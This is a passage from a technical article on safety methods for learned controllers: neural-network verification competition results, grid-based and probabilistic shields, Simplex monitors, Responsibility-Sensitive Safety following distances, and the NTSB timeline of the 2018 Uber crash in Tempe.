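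Verifying the network with the spikes takes at most four cases, one for each combination of states of its two first-layer ReLUs. In each case, the possible pairs form a triangle, a line segment or a single point. Even the ordinary triangle relaxation then gives a lower bound of at least 1, so there is no need to relax whole layers together.

With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, as with exact checking. But the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds are good enough, and it can stop at any time with the remaining cases undecided. How much is lost to approximation therefore depends on how long the operator is willing to wait. Branch and bound is complete, meaning that with unlimited time it settles every question, and nothing is then lost.

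A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases but takes longer on each. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, branching with the tightest whole-layer relaxation never needs more cases than branching with a single-neuron one, and in one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer. The most successful verifiers have mainly used looser but faster linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases at once.

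### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition measures the progress of this approach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to another 1,182, leaving 209 instances, or 6.2 per cent, unsolved. The second-place verifier, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

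One entrant, SuperSimple, doesn't branch, so it is useful for measuring the loss from approximation. It searches for a counterexample, then tries two versions of CROWN and stops without a result if neither proves the specification. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks. Size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Benchmark | Network size | Instances | Proved without branching | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
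|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| CORA images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 0 | 127 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 0 | 139 | 23 |
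| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance in the first three benchmarks, so the exact number of false alarms from the simpler method, SuperSimple, is known. SuperSimple failed to prove 257 of 418 safe instances in sentence classification and 85 of 139 in ACAS Xu, or about 61 per cent of each. In malware detection it missed only 1 of 121. The same relaxation can therefore miss most safe instances or almost none, depending on the network and the specification.

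Branching removed all these false alarms within 20 seconds per instance for the sentences and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues first worked on the ACAS Xu networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the 116-second limit.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, though some allow changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but 77 of their 200 instances remained unsolved. Transformers contain several kinds of curved function in addition to ReLUs, and each needs its own relaxation. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had already reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification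 easier.

The shares of unsolved images for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are higher than they would be on an unfiltered set, because the designers removed images that basic CROWN-style bounds could already prove safe. This also helps explain why SuperSimple proved none of the remaining images safe. The time limit was 100 seconds per image, and verifiers might settle more images with a longer limit.

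Another verifier, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer instances were safe. This may be correct, but the competition could hardly check it. The organisers mark a claim of safety as wrong only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which their own attack succeeded. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers if its program contains errors or rounds numbers carelessly. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

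Certified training makes verification easier, but it hasn't removed the need for branching. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, which took about 35 days of computing time in total.

The undecided images can affect which network an engineer chooses. Two of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and one was a wider version of the other. The narrower one had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent, with 6.58 per cent of images undecided. The wider one had a certified accuracy of 60.28 per cent, but 14.33 per cent were undecided, so its true robustness could be as high as 74.61 per cent, compared with at most 72.62 for the narrower one. An engineer who chose by certified accuracy would pick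 the narrower network, even though the wider one had higher accuracy on unaltered images (85.37 per cent against 83.54) and may also be more robust.

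## Shields computed on a grid of states

A shield can keep a system safe even where a verifier leaves part of its network's behaviour unproved. SPICE plans a few steps ahead at every moment, but designers can also compute the whole shield in advance. The running system then only has to look up which actions let it stay safe forever. The shields of Könighofer and colleagues work this way on a finite set of states. A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so its designers must first divide the range of possible states into boxes.

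### From boxes to permitted actions

The boxes form a grid with one dimension for each quantity in the state. An algorithm first deletes every box that contains a forbidden state. It then removes an action from a box if the action could lead from any point in that box to a deleted box, and it deletes any box that has no actions left. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the system can then stay among the remaining boxes for ever.

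The shield doesn't distinguish between states in the same box, so it permits the same actions in all of them. If an action is safe from almost everywhere in a box but could go wrong from a single point, the algorithm removes it from the whole box.

In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, an Aalborg University thesis, Brorholt (2022) tried the method on a game simple enough to check by hand. The player must cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast move covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09, so eight fast moves always win, covering at least 1.04 in at most 0.72.

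With boxes 0.1 wide, the starting box covers distances and times between 0 and 0.1. After a fast move, the distance may be as low as 0.13, which falls in the box that begins at 0.1. The time may be almost 0.19, which falls in the box that ends at 0.2. The next calculation starts from the worst corner of that box, at distance 0.1 and time 0.2. Each move therefore counts as only 0.1 of distance and a full 0.1 of time, so in the calculation the player reaches the finish just after time runs out. The algorithm deletes the starting box, although the real game is easy to win.

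Boxes 0.05 wide give the same result. With boxes 0.02 wide, a fast move counts as 0.12 of distance and 0.1 of time, so nine fast moves are enough to win and the starting box is not removed. This agrees with Brorholt's computation, in which 0.02 was the first width to permit any action at the start. The three grids have 144, 576 and 3,600 boxes.

Halving the width of a grid's boxes multiplies their number by four if the grid covers two quantities and by 1,024 if it covers ten. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) computed shields for a car that follows another car. On a grid of 190,000 boxes, their method classified the starting state as unsafe. Halving the width of the boxes gave a usable shield but increased their number to 1.5 million.

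### A ball that must keep bouncing

The Aalborg group's main example is a ball that loses between 3 and 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce. A controller can hit the ball downwards ten times a second, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to a stop, and the controller should use as few hits as possible. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, and Brorholt's thesis used a grid of 520,000 boxes.

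Working out where each box can lead is the slow part. In the 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of doing it. One used reachability software, which encloses every possible outcome and so gives a sound shield. This method needed 3.6 million boxes and 41 hours. A coarser time step cut the time to about 24 hours, but the starting state was then classified as unsafe. With 900,000 boxes, the method produced no shield.

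The other method simulated the ball from evenly spaced points in each box. With 16 points per box, this took 19 minutes on the large grid and about 2 minutes on the smaller one. Simulation can miss an outcome, so these shields aren't sound. With only four points per box on the smaller grid, Brorholt and colleagues found a run in which the ball stopped. With 16 or more, they found none in a million runs with random actions.

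Sampling probably works this well because it misses a few possible outcomes, which helps offset the impossible ones that the grid adds. A test on a voltage converter fits this explanation. On the coarsest grid, two sample points per dimension gave a shield that never failed in testing. Using three or four points followed the stricter rule more closely and so permitted less, and the algorithm rejected the starting state.

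A grid also has to end somewhere, and the choice of edge can affect what the shield forbids. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the designer decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the ball's shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, because the ball might then leave the grid. A fast ball is in no danger of stopping, so the intended rule doesn't require this restriction. The restriction disappears if leaving the grid counts as safe, but that choice is correct only if nothing can go wrong outside the grid.

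### Boxes that fit the boundary

Many grids need small boxes only because the safe set has curved or slanted edges. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance. The object never hits the obstacle, but on a coarse square grid, some point in each box leads to a box nearer the obstacle, so the algorithm keeps deleting boxes until none is left. If the designer describes the same motion by angle and radius, the radius never changes and the obstacle's edge is a straight line. The algorithm then deletes only the boxes that the obstacle occupies.

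For the ball, the useful quantity is energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Per kilogram, it equals 9.81 times the height plus half the square of the velocity. A ball with less than 39.24 joules per kilogram can't rise to 4 metres, so the controller can't save it. This limit is a curve on a grid of height and velocity, but a straight line on a grid of energy and velocity. The new grid needed 650 boxes instead of 520,000, and the shield took 1.3 seconds to compute.

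The smaller grid didn't make the controllers worse. Controllers trained with the new shield averaged 36.6 hits, compared with 37.6 for the old shield and 39.9 for no shield.

In another test, a satellite had to avoid several obstacles while collecting rewards at random places. Changing the grid's coordinates to angle and radius reduced it from 176,400 boxes to 27,300 and raised the average reward from 0.79 to 1.50. The old grid had blocked a wide ring of safe states around the central obstacle. This comparison comes close to directly measuring the reward lost to approximation, since the intended rule and the learning method stayed the same. The old grid lost almost half the reward earned with the new one. The full loss may be larger, because the new shield is also an approximation. Brorholt and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

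Finding good coordinates takes some knowledge of the system. A grid in energy and height, instead of energy and velocity, marks every box unsafe because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling. For a pole balanced on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable constant quantity. They instead ran the algorithm for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary, and used the distance from that curve as a new coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 boxes to 400.

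### What "minimal interference" means

Researchers often describe their shields as minimally interfering or maximally permissive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write that their shield forbids actions "only if they could endanger safe system behavior". The shield checks this using an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that may overestimate what the real surroundings can do, so it may block useful actions that are in fact safe.

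Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield's braking point depends on the abstraction. Suppose the real car always stops within 20 metres, but the abstraction allows for stopping distances of up to 60 metres. A minimally interfering shield then brakes 60 metres from the edge, because braking any later would be unsafe in the abstraction. The shield is as permissive as it can be, but it still brakes 40 metres earlier than the real car needs to.

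The same holds for a grid. In the distance game, the grid of 144 boxes also gives a maximally permissive shield, but it permits no move from the starting state.

### Adding the shield before or after training

A program trained without a shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the program can then perform poorly or even fail, because it never learned a safe alternative. Brorholt's thesis measured this effect on the bouncing ball, using the same shield in every shielded case. Each run lasted 120 seconds, or 1,200 decisions.

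| Controller | Hits per run | Decisions changed by the shield | Stops per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the shield | 36.9 | not applicable | 0 |
| Trained and run without a shield | 39.5 | none | 0.006 |
| Trained without, shield added afterwards | 63.7 | 3.4% | 0 |
| Never hits by choice, shield only | 69.2 | 5.8% | 0 |

Adding the shield after training raised the number of hits by 61 per cent, although it changed only 3.4 per cent of decisions, or about 41 per run. Each change turned a decision not to hit into a hit, so the shield caused about 41 of the 64 hits, often at inefficient moments. The shielded controller performed only slightly better than one that never chose to hit the ball.

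The controller trained with the shield needed fewer hits than the unshielded one. It could learn to hit the ball at better moments, before the shield had to intervene, and it spent no time exploring states from which the ball would stop. The grid may still have limited the controller's efficiency, since Brorholt suggests that a finer one might improve it further.

The car-following test in the 2023 paper gave a similar result. Adding the shield after training led to a cost of 11,371, compared with 6,912 for a controller trained with it. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost performance by changing which safe action replaced a rejected one. Choosing actions that led to fewer interventions reduced them from 13.5 to 11.4 per run but raised the cost by 3.7 per cent. Choosing the lowest-cost actions reduced the cost by 5.3 per cent but raised interventions to 17.4 per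 run. A lower intervention rate therefore doesn't always mean a lower cost.

The two controllers in each comparison obeyed the same stricter rule, so the difference between them comes from imposing the rule on a controller that didn't train with it, not from the approximation. A stricter rule can make this loss larger because it conflicts with more of what the controller learned. Someone who adds a shield to a finished controller sees this loss and the loss from approximation combined. With the ball, they would see hits rise from 39.5 to 63.7 and might well decide that the shield is too strict and loosen it, even though retraining would remove the whole increase.

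### Shields that allow some risk

Grid shields forbid any possible failure, however unlikely. If the intended rule allows a small risk, this is another way of strengthening it. A better shield would keep the total risk under the limit and never interfere with a controller that already does so, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield can exist in some systems.

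The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends the system to state A or state B. Each state has one safe action and one that always fails, and the rule allows a 50 per cent risk of failure. A controller meets the limit if it chooses the failing action in only one state, but always fails if it chooses it in both. Suppose the system is in A and the controller proposes the failing action. The shield can't determine what the controller would have done in B. Blocking the action may interfere with a controller that meets the limit. But if the shield permits the action in A and, by the same reasoning, in B, the total risk can reach 100 per cent.

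One response is a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the controller would have taken the greatest possible risks wherever the shield lacks information. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the example it blocks the failing action in both states. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields were about as strict as shields that allow no risk.

A better response is to decide in advance where to allocate the permitted risk. A shield that allows the failing action in A but never in B has the same guarantee as the pessimistic shield and permits more. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of the actions a controller has tried to take. They add one recorded choice at a time, together with the history that led to it, and keep the choice only if the total risk stays within the limit.

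The table shows their results for a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignored safety. Without a shield, the risk of a crash was 24 per cent, above the limit of 20 per cent.

| Shield | Actions allowed | Crash risk | Extra memory | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 20.7% | 0% | 1.7 MB | 2,700 |
| Ignores history | 23.9% | 5.4% | 194 MB | 1,200 |
| Uses history, built while running | 53.8% | 16.0% | 432 MB | 700 |
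| Uses history, built from records | 65.6% | 20.0% | 229 MB | 1,600 |

The controller exceeded the limit by only 4 percentage points, but the zero-risk shield blocked nearly four-fifths of its actions. The best history-based shield allowed three times as many actions and still met the limit. It used 229 megabytes of extra memory, which is over 100 times as much as the zero-risk shield but little for an ordinary computer.

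The advantage depends on the limit and the controller. With a 1 per cent limit, the same method allowed 21.8 per cent of this controller's actions, barely more than the zero-risk shield. For a random controller, the method allowed no more than the zero-risk shield even at the 20 per cent limit, while the shield that ignores history allowed 81.2 per cent, up from 72.2. A random controller rarely repeats the same history, so it gains little from permissions tied to exact histories.

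The version built while running must block each new choice the first time it comes up and can permit it only from the next run onwards. If it permitted new choices at once, the system could exceed the risk limit even though the shield checks the total risk before each addition. In the coin example, a run that reached A would add permission for the failing action at A, and a run that reached B would add permission for the failing action at B. Each updated shield would meet the limit, but the system would fail whichever way the coin landed.

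### Why a large certified region can still mean many interventions

Shields can intervene often even when the controller rarely causes accidents. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) added a shield to five controllers that steered a simulated particle around obstacles. Without the shield, the controllers had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. The shield prevented every collision but changed 5.3 to 11 per cent of actions. Some of the extra interventions may have been needed, because a controller may propose the same dangerous action several times in a row after the shield blocks it.

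Checking every action also made the controllers 31 to 40 times slower. To avoid this, Corsi and colleagues verify beforehand a region of inputs where the network's actions are safe, and run the shield only outside that region.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends this to robots that use large pretrained models to follow instructions in everyday language. These models are far too big to verify, so the large model only passes a short list of numbers to a small network, which also reads the safety sensors and chooses the action. The verifier checks the small network for every list that the large model could send. Its certificates rely partly on sampling, and the target is that at most 0.5 per cent of inputs in the certified region are unsafe.

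| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions changed | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The two indoor robots had the same task and sensors, but the one with the larger certified region had more than nine times as many interventions. The certified share measures volume, and a robot spends most of its time in a small part of the possible inputs. If that part lies mostly outside the certified region, the shield will run often. The shield changes an action only if the network proposes an unsafe one, so the intervention rate also depends on how well the network behaves there.

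Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit that accounts for the first of these effects. The share of steps outside the certified region is at most the uncertified share of inputs multiplied by the robot's peak density, which is 1 if the robot visits all inputs equally often and higher if it visits some more than others. For the pretrained indoor model, 8.8 per cent of inputs are uncertified, so a peak density of 10 gives a limit of 88 per cent.

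Their limit on lost reward is looser still, because it also multiplies by the number of steps. An indoor run can last 500 steps, so even with equal visits the limit is 44 times the highest possible reward. The limit shows that enlarging the certified region helps in principle, but it can't be used to predict how much reward a real robot will lose.

The pretrained indoor model's success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points when the shield changed just over 1 per cent of its actions. Collisions already counted as failures, so the lost runs would otherwise have reached the goal. On a physical robot running a related controller, the shield was active on 7.8 per cent of steps and the success rate stayed at 61.1 per cent. Without the shield, the robot collided in 27.8 per cent of runs. The robot completed only 18 runs with the shield, too few to detect a small drop in success.

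### Handing control to a backup

The Simplex architecture is an older method related to shielding. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A monitor predicts which states the system could reach and gives the backup full control if any of them is dangerous. It has to predict far enough ahead for the backup to recover. If it encloses the possible states in a simple shape at every step, the approximation errors accumulate.

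Suppose an object circles a central point, turning by an eighth of a circle at each step, and its starting position is known to within 1 centimetre in each direction. The possible positions form a small square, which tilts as the object moves. If the monitor stores only upright boxes, it has to replace the tilted square with an upright one that is √2 times as wide. It does the same at every step, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide. The object is then back where it started, still to within 1 centimetre in each direction. If an obstacle lies 10 centimetres outside the circle at that point, the monitor switches to the backup, although the object could not come within 8 centimetres of the obstacle.

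As with SPICE's horizon, shorter predictions reduce the error but can come too late. More flexible shapes can also reduce it. Walter and colleagues use zonotopes, a family of convex shapes that includes tilted boxes. Rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the error wouldn't grow in this example. Curved motion still adds some error at each step, and researchers are still working on finding tight enclosures for complex systems.

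A needless handover can be worse than a needless correction by a shield. The correction lasts for a single step, but the backup keeps control until the monitor, using the same loose boxes, predicts that the main controller can safely take over again.

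## Self-driving cars: worst-case following distances and suppressed emergency braking

A Simplex monitor has to predict where its own machine could go, but a car on a public road also has to allow for other drivers, who may react to what it does. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a rule that avoids most of this prediction. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets limits on how hard cars will brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. A car can then use these limits to calculate a safe following distance with a single formula.

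### Careful, but not perfectly safe

No driver can rule out every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would prevent it from driving at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore based RSS on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, a car must never cause an accident and must allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

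They wanted the rule to be sound, useful and efficiently checkable. They call a rule sound if it matches how people interpret the duty of care, which differs from the word's usual sense in verification. They also wanted to prove that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rule.

A useful rule lets a car drive without blocking traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a rule that is too restrictive, a possible reading of "careful" in which a car's actions must never affect other road users. A car that followed it could change lanes only if the gap was large enough for everyone else to carry on undisturbed.

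Checking whether an action is safe is difficult because a harmless-looking action can lead to a crash much later. If a car can choose among 100 combinations of steering and acceleration at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences over ten steps, before considering what other drivers might do. RSS avoids this search by having the car check each nearby vehicle separately. Each check gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit.

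The proof is by induction. Suppose the rear car is now at a safe distance from the car in front. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and the formula guarantees that it can do so without a collision. The same argument then applies from the new starting point, so the car never has to look further ahead.

Checking vehicles in pairs also limits what the rule can require. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out a requirement that a car speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car might have to brake for a third vehicle at the same time. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together.

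### The formula

The worst case for a following car is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for, while the following car is still accelerating. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least bᵣ, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

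Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 56.3 metres. The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, travelling 15.4 metres and reaching 31.5 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore about 83 metres.

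*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that the RSS rule for following another car is both safe and optimal. Any excess distance therefore comes from the rule's assumptions rather than its formula. The same was true of the shield that braked 60 metres from a cliff.

Some of the 83 metres comes from real uncertainty about when the front car will brake. But 12 metres come from assuming that the rear car accelerates during its response time, which its own computer may be able to rule out.

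A larger part comes from setting separate limits on the two braking rates. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, argue that grip depends mainly on the road and the weather, and differs little between makes of tyre. Two cars on the same stretch of road should therefore be able to brake at similar rates. If both brake at the same unknown rate between 4 and 8, the safe distance is never more than 27 metres. The other 56 metres come from allowing the front car to have good grip while the rear car has poor grip, which is the same dependency effect as in x − x.

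Real cars may still differ in their brakes, tyres and loads, so 27 metres would sometimes be too short. Assuming a low braking rate for the rear car also lets it brake more gently, which is more comfortable and gives the driver behind more time to react.

### Loosening the rule through its parameters

If a designer assumes that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives 21 metres instead of 83. The formula and the proof stay the same, and the car still complies with RSS. Whether this is a correction or a weakening depends on how hard the car can actually brake. If it follows at 21 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car about 2.6 seconds after that car starts to brake, with a speed difference of 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour).

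Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the parameters involves a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness. If the rule allowed for a front car that could stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source RSS library, suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated car, an acceleration of 3.5, and braking rates of 4 and 8. Intel warns that a wide gap between the two braking rates makes it impossible to join dense traffic, yet modern cars can brake at up to 12. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead sets the rear car's braking rate at 6 so that the formula roughly matches a German rule of thumb, in which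 the distance in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 54 metres in the example.

The table applies these values to two cars at 30 metres per second. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance.

| Assumptions | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Example, rear car brakes at 8 | 21 m | 4,130 |
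| Example, no acceleration before braking | 71 m | 1,420 |
| Example, front car stops instantly | 139 m | 750 |
| Intel's suggested values | 116 m | 890 |
| Values matched to the German rule of thumb | 53 m | 1,850 |

Several of these distances are too long by the standard that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply elsewhere in their paper. There they consider requiring a car to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden in front of the one it is following. At 30 metres per second, the gap would have to be about 45 metres, and they reject the idea because drivers commonly keep much less. A car can instead assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.

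Intel chose its limit on sideways acceleration to make the rule workable. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. RSS has to allow for a neighbouring car that drifts sideways throughout a 2-second response time before straightening out. To keep this movement within half a metre, Intel assumes a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 metres per second squared. Cars can accelerate sideways much faster than this, but a higher limit would stop two cars from driving side by side in ordinary lanes.

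### How close people drive

Althoff and Lösch compared these distances with real traffic, using camera recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard and 6,101 on a motorway in the United States. They assumed that every car could brake at 8 m/s², calculated the safe distance at each recorded moment, and excluded cars that were more than five times that distance behind the car in front.

With a human reaction time of 2 seconds, the gap was too short in 51.6 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 61.0 per cent on the motorway. If automated cars had driven in exactly the same way but reacted in 0.3 seconds, the shares would have fallen to 3.3 and 1.1 per cent.

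They also tested the common objection that a car keeping a safe distance would invite others to cut in. For human drivers, the gap to the car behind just after a lane change was too short in 48.3 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 78.6 per cent on the motorway. For automated cars, the figures were 10.6 and 14.1 per cent. Many drivers had moved into gaps that were already too short, so following more closely wouldn't reliably keep them out.

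These results depend heavily on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard. If they do, reacting in 0.3 seconds instead of 2 cuts the safe distance at 30 metres per second from 60 metres to 9. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8, the automated car needs 65 metres, even with the faster reaction and no acceleration before braking. Unequal braking adds less distance at low speeds, but on a fast road a quick reaction can't make up for such pessimistic assumptions. Althoff and Lösch also assumed that the automated car could track every vehicle around it without extra delay.

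Other studies found fewer violations. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) used a reaction time of 1 second and found that drivers in a German merging scenario were too close about 8 per cent of the time. In both the German and Chinese recordings, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. It found many more violations than earlier work that left out the reaction time.

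*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Just over half of drivers always kept to the safe-distance rule, and most of the rest broke it only slightly. Some of the worst violations were sensor errors in which two vehicles appeared to overlap.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies count moments, drivers or lane changes and use different rules, but they show that a car following a cautious version of the formula would often leave more room than the drivers around it. They don't measure how much traffic would slow down, since real drivers would react to the longer gaps. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) considers this question for junctions without traffic lights. It criticises RSS as conservative because each car decides alone and cars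 cross in order of arrival, and proposes that cars communicate to agree on who has right of way.

### Recent revisions and standards

Researchers have since tried to fit the parameters more closely to the situation. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of other vehicles, estimates their braking and acceleration limits from their recent motion, partly to make RSS less conservative. This could shorten the required following distance considerably, but a driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard in an emergency.

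*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on computers outside the vehicle. Any communication delay adds to the response time. In the worked example, an extra tenth of a second adds about 5.5 metres to the safe distance.

In 2022, the professional body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users in safety models. IEEE (2026) reports that a May 2026 amendment covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber. IEEE (2024) describes a companion recommended practice for choosing values for the assumptions and checking the choice. Developers therefore have a shared method, but not the fixed values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted from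 regulators.

### Braking for something that isn't there

RSS takes the positions and speeds of nearby objects as given. If a sensor reports a car that doesn't exist, even a perfect formula will make the vehicle brake for it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) explain in *Vision Zero* that manufacturers tune automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars to produce very few false alarms, because sudden hard braking frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end crash. As a result, these systems miss more real hazards.

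Most of them also wait until a collision is one or two seconds away at the current difference in speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second could be 3 centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99 without triggering the brakes. A safeguard tuned to intervene rarely can still prevent many accidents. The 2018 paper cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

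The paper proposes a version of RSS for human drivers that brakes earlier and builds up the force gradually. A false alarm would then do less harm, so the system could respond to less certain detections and work at higher speeds. The system has to brake earlier because building up the force gradually lengthens the stopping distance. If a car at 30 metres per second takes 2 seconds to reach a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 29 metres more to stop than if it reached that rate at once.

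Drivers could switch the system off with a button. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect few to do so, because most people hardly notice electronic stability control, which prevents skids. They did not test this prediction on drivers.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following timeline.

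| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Changed to "other", partly in its path, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Changed to "bicycle", fully in its path, and began a one-second delay |
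| 0.2 | 41 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | Gave up control as the operator took the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds.

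Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay out of concern that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

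After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gently, even though braking harder would make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the car was already too close when it recognised the emergency, so it never braked hard.

Uber's limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. The limit on how quickly braking could build up accounted for most of the remaining difference. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties.

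### The factory braking system

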